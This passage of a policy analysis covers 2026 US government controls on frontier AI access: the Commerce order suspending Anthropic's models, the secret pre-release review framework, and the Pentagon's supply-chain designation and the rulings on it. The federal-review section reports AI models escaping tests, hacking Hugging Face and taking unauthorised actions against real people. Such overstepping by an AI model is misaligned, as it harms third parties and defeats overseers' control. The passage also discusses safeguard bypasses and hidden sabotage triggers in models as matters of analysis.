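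The Cursor notice resembled *Aspen* in that OpenAI was ending a business relationship of nearly four years, and IDC thought it was willing to sacrifice revenue to control how its best models reached programmers. But a plaintiff would first have to prove that OpenAI had monopoly power or was close to getting it, and then deal with Musk's sworn admission, which gave OpenAI an ordinary business reason to distrust the buyer. An American provider therefore has little legal need to present a commercial cutoff as a safety measure. It has more reason to do so in Europe if it becomes dominant, because a genuine danger could excuse a refusal that would otherwise be illegal there.

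## Government orders that work through a provider's controls

In the disputes over Windsurf and Cursor, a company decided which customer to stop serving, but a government can also make that decision and leave the provider to carry it out. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreigners from using them. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, including Americans.

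### How an order about foreigners reached everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order as a private letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

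Americans could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. Suppose 500 employees of an Ohio firm send requests through an internal tool that uses one API key. Anthropic would see one American customer, even if 20 of those employees were Canadian. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers to look for any coding tool or automated system that passed foreign employees' requests on to the two models.

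Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An imperfect check would have been risky. If it wrongly passed 1% of foreign nationals, it would have let through 10,000 out of every million, and the government could have treated each case as an unlicensed export. The company could immediately reject every request that named either model, which was much safer.

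Reddie (2026) says in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. American customers who lost the models had a reason to complain to Washington. Anthropic's technical explanation is convincing by itself for Fable 5, which anyone could buy. It is less convincing for Mythos 5, because a small group of vetted partners could probably have identified their American staff within days.

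Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, removed the problem for Mythos 5. It exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, so Anthropic only had to know who employed a user. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models.

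| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Partners that Anthropic had vetted | Anyone |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | Over 100 approved US organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them | No customers |
| From 1 July | The approved US organisations, with more to follow | Anyone |

The last row is odd because Commerce no longer required a licence for either model, yet Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on restoring Mythos 5 to its other partners, at home and abroad. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) records the measure as revoked that same day. The government therefore kept some influence over which customers could use Mythos 5 after the licence requirement had ended.

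### What Anthropic promised

A narrow way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards had prompted the order, so Anthropic trained a new classifier to address it. The company said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming.

Anthropic's other promises covered much more than that weakness. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms in Lutnick's letter of 30 June. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

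Anthropic's version was more detailed. It offered designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, prompt warning of serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for government research. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation, and Anthropic had already said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The promises may therefore have been a small concession, but Anthropic made them while its best models were off the market.

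### How dangerous was the reported weakness?

Officials learned of the weakness from research at Amazon. As Anthropic's main cloud backer, Amazon had a financial reason not to exaggerate it, although Amazon also develops its own models.

Lutnick wrote that he feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could exploit the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) criticises much of his legal reasoning but accepts that public information about the models' offensive abilities gave this fear a factual basis. Anthropic had supplied much of that information. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks thought Amodei had alarmed people but admitted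 there was some truth in the warning.

However, not every weakness in a dangerous model's safeguards is dangerous. When Anthropic repeated the work in Amazon's report with other models, at least eight of them, including older versions of Claude and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, matched the most serious result. A foreign intelligence service would have gained little from a technique that only let it do what it could already do with a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but outside experts supported the company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists asked the government to lift the restrictions. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved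 customers* (2026).

The weakness also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Vetted partners already had that model with fewer safeguards, so they had much less need of a way around them. A second reported concern fits Mythos better. According to Semafor, US officials worried that Anthropic had given the model to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* instead describes a concern that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cautions that reports of this motive rely on anonymous sources.

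If both worries were genuine, together they would explain the whole order, and why Mythos 5 returned first to a list of American organisations. But they would not show that the order was proportionate, since Commerce could have asked Anthropic to remove a particular partner, or set a deadline for fixing the classifier. A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release.

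Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, when a member asked about a reported warning from Amazon's chief executive. He said the government had made its own assessment of the risks, which was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, because strong safeguards may still be too weak for a very dangerous model. But Anthropic's account makes the missing assessment more important, since it could show why the government acted even though its own researchers reportedly found the safeguards strong.

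### A company already in dispute with the government

The order came a few months after the administration put Anthropic on a national security blacklist during a dispute over military uses of Claude, which the next section covers. This history makes it reasonable to ask whether the government was punishing the company.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. According to Axios, the administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. Both accounts could describe the same conversations. Once a request failed, officials would have turned to a formal order whether they believed in the danger or were angry about the refusal.

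Lutnick added to the suspicion when he lifted the controls. He wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. AI researchers use that word for whether a system pursues the aims its makers intend. Lutnick's phrase could refer to political loyalty as easily as to cooperation on security. But it is a single remark, and the agreed terms are better evidence of what he wanted. Neither his reported conditions nor Anthropic's list mentions surveillance or autonomous weapons, the subjects of the earlier dispute, so the published terms don't show that the administration used the shutdown to win that dispute.

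The treatment of OpenAI also counts against a purely personal motive. OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration, but it limited its new model on 26 June at the government's request. Anthropic, however, received an order with criminal penalties rather than a request.

Whatever its motive, the government gained leverage over Anthropic from the shutdown. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that investors would worry if the government could turn off the company's models whenever it liked. Investors still had reason to worry after 30 June because Lutnick had the right to reimpose the controls.

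### A law written for other things

Export controls normally restrict the movement of goods, software and technical information to other countries or foreign nationals. Reddie, who teaches public policy at Berkeley, says they fit a hosted model badly because the model's files stay on American computers and a foreign customer receives only answers. Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, and Mayer Brown's lawyers and members of Congress found problems with both.

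| Legal ground | What it allows | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security | The act has its own process for identifying such technologies, with review by several agencies and public notice |
| Export Administration Regulations, section 744.22(b) | A licence requirement when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia | The order covered every foreign person from every country |

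Treating access as an export at all was also questionable. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the same bureau had advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no underlying technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the bureau power over remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

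Lutnick used what officials call an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Kessler said such letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and he confirmed that no interagency review took place. Skipping that review saves time in an emergency, but it also meant that few people outside the Commerce Department had to agree that there was an emergency.

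On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether the ability that worried him was unique to Anthropic's models, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and what criteria would end the restriction (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls after 18 days, which may leave a court with little to decide.

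Of the three explanations, an improvised use of a badly fitting law has the strongest support, from the text of the rules and the department's own past advice. This explanation is compatible with either motive. An official facing a real emergency might have stretched the only law available, and an official with a grudge could have used it just as easily, since nobody outside the department had to check the reason first.

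### What Executive Order 14409 allows

President Trump had created a different process ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets out how the government can review a model before release.

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
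2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building would qualify.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early in order to protect critical infrastructure.

Every step the order sets out for developers is voluntary. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days for review instead of 30. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, the 30 days run before the release to partners rather than to the public. The public may therefore wait much longer than a month. If Mythos Preview had gone through a full review before its nine weeks with partners, the wait would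 have been about 13 weeks.

Trump's order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model. This stops officials from citing that section as their authority, but it does not take away powers they have under other laws. Lutnick's 12 June demand for a licence relied on export-control law, so it did not contradict the wording, even though the wording seemed to rule out such a demand.

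Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned early on that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary arrangements. By July Kessler was encouraging them to feel that way. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. Developers can still refuse a review, but they now do so knowing what happened to Anthropic.

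### GPT-5.6 Sol and its first 20 customers

OpenAI was the first to release a model under this pressure. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 became partly available again, the company offered GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers, whom it did not name.

Accounts differ on how much the government decided. An Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne said the administration had approved the customers. OpenAI, quoted by Mayer Brown, said the partners' "participation has been shared with the government". Sharing a list gives the government less control than submitting it for approval, but the difference is small if officials can object to a name and the company expects trouble for ignoring them.

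OpenAI did not think Sol was dangerous enough to require this. It said the model was better at finding and repairing weaknesses than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. OpenAI also cited uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for releasing it in stages, so it might have chosen some delay anyway. But it objected to the government's role, saying it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite what the company considered optimal.

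The wider release followed on 9 July, giving the first customers a 13-day lead. This was shorter than the nine weeks for Mythos Preview, but it could still matter when two security companies are competing for the same client. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest model: "No law. No process. No oversight." Nobody has shown that officials used the list to reward political friends, but outsiders cannot rule it out because the names are not public. Anthropic, by contrast, had published the names of its main partners in April.

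### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

In July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Gold Eagle*, says it is meant to pool and rank flaws in critical infrastructure and coordinate repairs. This matches Trump's order for the Treasury to set up such a body with voluntary help from industry. The clearinghouse could address the problem Anthropic's partners had in June, when they were finding flaws faster than anyone could repair them.

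Days later CNBC reported a much larger role, citing people who spoke anonymously, in a story republished as ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). According to one of them, Gold Eagle would have the White House decide which companies could use new models. Future releases would need explicit government approval for every partner, a claim also attributed to one person. Quartz noted that this would put the future of Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak in doubt.

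A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves private companies' releases. The official said that companies choose whether to take part in tests and meetings, and that they alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

The text of the order partly supports the denial. It gives the clearinghouse no say over access, and it has developers collaborate with the government on partner lists. But the official's claim that companies decide everything was untrue for Anthropic the previous month, in June. Lutnick had attached a list of approved organisations to a letter, and Anthropic could not legally give Mythos 5 to a foreign national outside that list. CNBC's account of a permanent approval system remains unproven.

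Later events don't fully match either account. Security teams have applied to Anthropic for access since October, and Anthropic vets them, so company-run programmes did survive. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership of the trusted-partner programme perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". It is still unclear how much influence officials have over the final lists.

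### A rulebook that only some companies have read

The administration finished the framework for these reviews at the start of August and presented it to selected companies on 4 August, but decided not to publish it. Most of what the public knows about it comes from people who were briefed, especially through Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*.

The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a "national security risk", but Axios' sources say it doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Employees' access would be limited. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) takes this to mean that a company's own staff might have to stop using its model while officials test it. Various officials would share the review, with no single agency in charge.

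Open-weight models are exempt for now, but *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials might include them later. The exemption is strange from a safety point of view, because an open-weight model can't be recalled after release, so checking it beforehand matters more. There are practical reasons for it, since the open-weight models that worry US officials most come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to volunteer. There was also commercial pressure. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, a leading American maker of open-weight models, met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the week before the briefing. The timing alone does not show that he obtained the exemption.

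Some smaller and open-source laboratories objected to being left out. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, relays a Semafor report that officials generally excluded them from the preview, but Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports hearing that a variety of smaller companies attended the August meeting. The laboratories complain that they may have to prepare for rules they cannot read, and that customers may come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

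The first complaint is well founded. A company that has read the framework can plan its tests and launch dates around a review, while a growing rival may not know that its next model qualifies. The second complaint is more speculative. An exempt laboratory avoids a delay of up to 30 days and can choose its own release date, which could outweigh the disadvantage of not having been reviewed. A bank that must justify its suppliers to a regulator might pay for a reviewed model, but a start-up choosing on price probably would not. So far, lower costs have given customers good reason to move towards open-weight models, and the laboratories have offered no figures showing that the framework is reversing that.

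Defenders of the secrecy told Mitchell that national security required it and that the document was still changing. National security is a good reason to keep the test itself secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them on purpose, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the rest. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that the benchmark might need to be classified but said, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." The government could publish the deadlines, the rules for choosing partners and the name of the responsible official without revealing any test questions.

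### The case for federal review

Most of the criticism concerns how the government acted. The case for some federal review is stronger than the events of June suggest. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is set in law, transparent and based on technical facts.

One argument is that companies have proved unreliable judges of their own models. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions over five days. Anthropic then confirmed three break-ins by its own models, and Meta disclosed another. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, so ordinary customers would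 not have seen the same behaviour, but the result shows what an outside tester can discover.

These incidents are a reason for earlier oversight than the framework provides. The models were being tested when they attacked, and some had not been released. At the August meeting, officials encouraged companies to submit models for review as close to release as possible, but OpenAI's models escaped at an earlier stage than that.

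The government also has information that companies lack. Its intelligence agencies may know which foreign groups are trying to obtain a model and which apparently harmless partners work with them. If the reported concern about the South Korean company was correct, Anthropic's vetting missed something that officials knew about.

A government might also choose partners more fairly. A provider has a commercial reason to favour large customers, whereas Trump's order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get advanced security tools. The R Street Institute feared that organisations like these would wait longest. They benefit only if officials choose them, and it is impossible to check whether that happened with GPT-5.6 Sol because the partners on its list are unnamed.

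However, government review delays a model's release. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat them on at least one benchmark. Sacks called this "concerning" and warned that America could lose the AI race if it slowed itself down with rules that other countries would ignore. A delay of up to 30 days is a small drawback if the review finds serious flaws, but reviews would improve safety less as freely available foreign models caught up.

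The main companies want different remedies. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI wants Congress to set one national standard, while Anthropic wants mandatory testing and would keep state laws unless Congress passes something equally strong. Google prefers an independent body that the industry supports and the federal government supervises. The article also quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who calls the present arrangement a system of "soft compliance", because a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees a security risk. In Congress, Trahan's bipartisan FRONTIER Act would move oversight to a civilian agency. (A later section discusses the AI Kill Switch Act.)

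In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Two days after news of their letter, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, had already filed a freedom-of-information request for it. A company left off a partner list therefore has no published criteria to cite, and the final section of Trump's order states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

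## Customers who fear the supplier's off switch

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, arguing that the company's control over its models endangered the United States. Officials feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it could not, because the military runs its own copies. In June the US government used Anthropic's control over its models to cut off foreigners' access to them.

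### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept these two restrictions but gave up most of the others. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible when they wrote existing laws.

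Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred the military's contractors from any commercial activity with the company. This account comes from Judge Rita Lin's ruling on the first of two lawsuits, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

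### The "veto"

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, made the formal case for the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain" and could disable or change the model during an operation.

Michael later explained that the "approval role" came from a meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two bans. A commander with only minutes to act could reasonably object to this. But the arrangement would have loosened the bans, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for a say in anything else.

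The memo also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses media reports in the court file to identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. The government never showed whether the executive had doubted the operation's morality or only Claude's ability to do the work.

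### What a fixed copy rules out

The military uses a separate version called Claude Gov. Anthropic hands over the model, and the Pentagon and its cloud companies test it before anyone uses it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores requests for risk, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The two bans existed only in the contract.

Michael's memo and the government's later arguments contain several separate fears, and different facts would settle each of them.

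| The fear | What would settle it | Evidence in the California case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stops or changes the model during an operation | Whether the machines accept commands from outside, and who can log in to them | Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model; the government offered no evidence that it could |
| The model "drifts" as Anthropic adds data | Whether the file's cryptographic hash changes after delivery | Deployed models do not change |
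| The model refuses a lawful military task | Giving the delivered copy such tasks and counting refusals | The Pentagon tests each version with prompts that imitate real work |
| Anthropic hides sabotage in the next version | Nothing can rule it out completely | The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model |
| Anthropic stops supplying new versions | The contract, and how long the old version stays useful | Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier |

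On the first two fears the evidence clearly favours Anthropic. By the summer the government had stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, and argued instead about future versions. (Anthropic did weaken some Fable 5 answers without telling users, but it did so on machines it controlled.)

The worry about future versions is more serious. If a supplier trained a model to fail whenever it saw a phrase that appears in one ordinary request in a million, a customer who tested the model on 100,000 ordinary requests would have about a 10% chance of seeing the failure. A careful saboteur would choose a phrase that no tester would think of. Every AI supplier could do this, so the possibility alone does not justify singling out Anthropic. The government's better argument is that Anthropic had named two things it did not want its model to do, which gave it a motive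 that a more compliant supplier would lack.

A supplier can also openly train a model to refuse certain requests, and those refusals remain in the delivered copy. Something similar happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude. The model refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. A customer can find such refusals by testing but may still need the supplier's help to remove them.

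### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence provision that Congress wrote in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it |
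| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

### The California judgment

Lin found that the § 3252 designation, Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors were all retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Amodei had argued publicly about the limits of military AI, and the government acted the day after his statement of 26 February. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

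The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly, and Lin held that it had failed to do so. The two bans had been in place for two years while the Pentagon gave Anthropic a high security clearance and praised its work. The government had also told the court that it feared secret changes to the model whatever its contract rights were. Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing.

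She also compared the stated fear with what officials did. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply the military, which would have meant treating the company as essential. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a contract: "I think we are very close here." Weeks later the government was discussing how to use Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. These actions are hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might poison its models.

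Lin held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond first. A short exchange would have corrected the mistake about remote access. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252. She stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the government in the other case, disagreed in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it does not explain why Hegseth's announcement should have required defence contractors to stop using Claude for civilian work.

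### The D.C. Circuit's decision

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" in § 4713 to mean skilfully controlling something, with or without a bad motive. He assumed that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his central finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might redesign Claude to keep it from doing authorised work.

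Anthropic told this court too that it had no kill switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". That concern is reasonable, because a military that depends on Claude will want the next version. But it is a slower risk than the mid-battle shutdown feared in Michael's memo, and it leaves the Pentagon time to test the new version or change suppliers.

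The majority also accepted the "clean break" with Anthropic, because checking every use of Claude by every contractor would have been slow and uncertain. It held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, since Anthropic later saw the evidence, responded, and lost its request for reconsideration in June. On free speech, Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for Anthropic's views on regulating AI.

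Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, similarly says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn a protection against foreign espionage into a means of coercing suppliers.

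Henderson's warning matters for safety controls in general. Under the majority's reading, a supplier that openly trains its model to refuse dangerous work has "manipulated" it. If the government wanted that work done, it could treat the refusal as a national security risk, no matter how good the supplier's reason was. Suppliers that depend on military contracts would then have an incentive to remove safeguards they believe in.

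The two rulings conflict less on the statutes than they seem to. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252, which is narrower, and the government had told his court that the two designations were "distinct agency actions". On free speech, the judges considered largely the same events but disagreed about what caused the designation. Lin has the stronger argument, because Michael's memo lists Anthropic's conduct in the press as a reason. Katsas could still be right that the refusal alone would have been enough to cause the designation, but only if signing would have ended the Pentagon's distrust. The government's filing in California suggests it would not have.

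On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the § 4713 designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal the California ruling.

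### Looking for a model nobody can switch off

In June, the US government ordered the kind of cutoff the Pentagon had feared in March, and users abroad lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days through no fault of their own. A foreign government that relies on a hosted American model therefore has to trust the White House as well as the company, and its contract with the company does not bind the White House.

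A hosted model from a domestic company removes the foreign government from this chain but leaves a supplier with an off switch. An open-weight model removes both the government and the supplier's off switch. But Katsas's argument about amber still applies. The owner of a downloaded model depends on its maker for a better one, and cannot be sure what was hidden in it during training. The owner also needs enough computers to run it.

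For most firms, the fear of a shutdown is a better reason to keep a spare model than to switch completely. If a firm loses $50,000 for each day without its usual model, and estimates a one-in-ten chance each year of an 18-day outage like June's, its expected loss is $90,000 a year (0.1 × 18 × $50,000). A spare open-weight model that could do two thirds of the work would save $60,000 of that, which may well cover its cost. If the firm moved entirely to the weaker model and lost $1,000 a day because of lower quality, it would give up $365,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of $90,000. A large saving on price could still make the move worthwhile.

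Backup models also make the effect of the events of June hard to measure, because a firm that has one ready will still send almost all its traffic to its usual supplier until the next outage.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that some customers left Anthropic. Within days of Trump's order, the government's personnel office blocked Claude, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models. One business partner, whose contract was worth millions of dollars a year to Anthropic, moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. More than 100 other business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, though that does not mean they switched suppliers.

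These customers left because the government had banned the supplier, not because they expected Anthropic to cut them off. The record also does not show that any of them chose an open-weight model. The American firms mentioned earlier that have moved work to cheap Chinese models did so mainly to save money. The events of June gave foreign governments and companies a strong reason to look for domestic or open-weight models, but cancelled contracts or traffic that did not return after 1 July would be better evidence of a shift.

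### Can restricting access make AI less safe?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to AI models may undermine safety. One way this could happen is that customers who fear losing access to a hosted model download one instead, and the provider's classifiers, suspensions and misuse checks stop applying to their work. If enough customers do this, the restriction could increase harm.

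Stricter limits on a hosted model can increase average harm if enough users leave for a more dangerous alternative. The share who must leave depends on how dangerous that alternative is. Say the average user of a hosted model with ordinary safeguards causes an expected harm of 10, and stricter limits reduce this to 4. A user who moves to an open-weight model without safeguards causes 16. If a share s of users leaves, the average harm is 4 + 12s, which exceeds 10 once more than half the users leave. If the open-weight model is less capable and its users cause a harm of only 8, the limits reduce average harm even if everyone leaves.

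An average also doesn't show which customers are leaving. A bank that wants a reliable service is unlikely to attack anyone, so its departure adds little danger, although the bank loses a provider that might notice criminals using stolen staff logins. An attacker's departure matters much more, but many attackers will already have avoided hosted models because providers can monitor them, so a new restriction won't cause them to leave.

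The best argument for restricting access anyway is that it gives defenders a head start. That head start can be short, since Kimi K3 came out only about five weeks after Fable 5 went on sale.

The June order damaged trust for little safety benefit. According to Anthropic, users who switched to the open-weight Kimi K2.7 kept the ability that had worried officials. The argument against restriction is much weaker when no downloadable model has the ability in question, because customers who switched to one would lose that ability.

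## What remote locks in other products became

The AI disputes span about 18 months and mostly involve two companies, so they cannot show what usually happens to a safety control over time. Makers of printers, trains, phones and processors have had similar powers for longer. They can lock part of a product a customer already owns, and some have had to defend doing so before regulators or courts.

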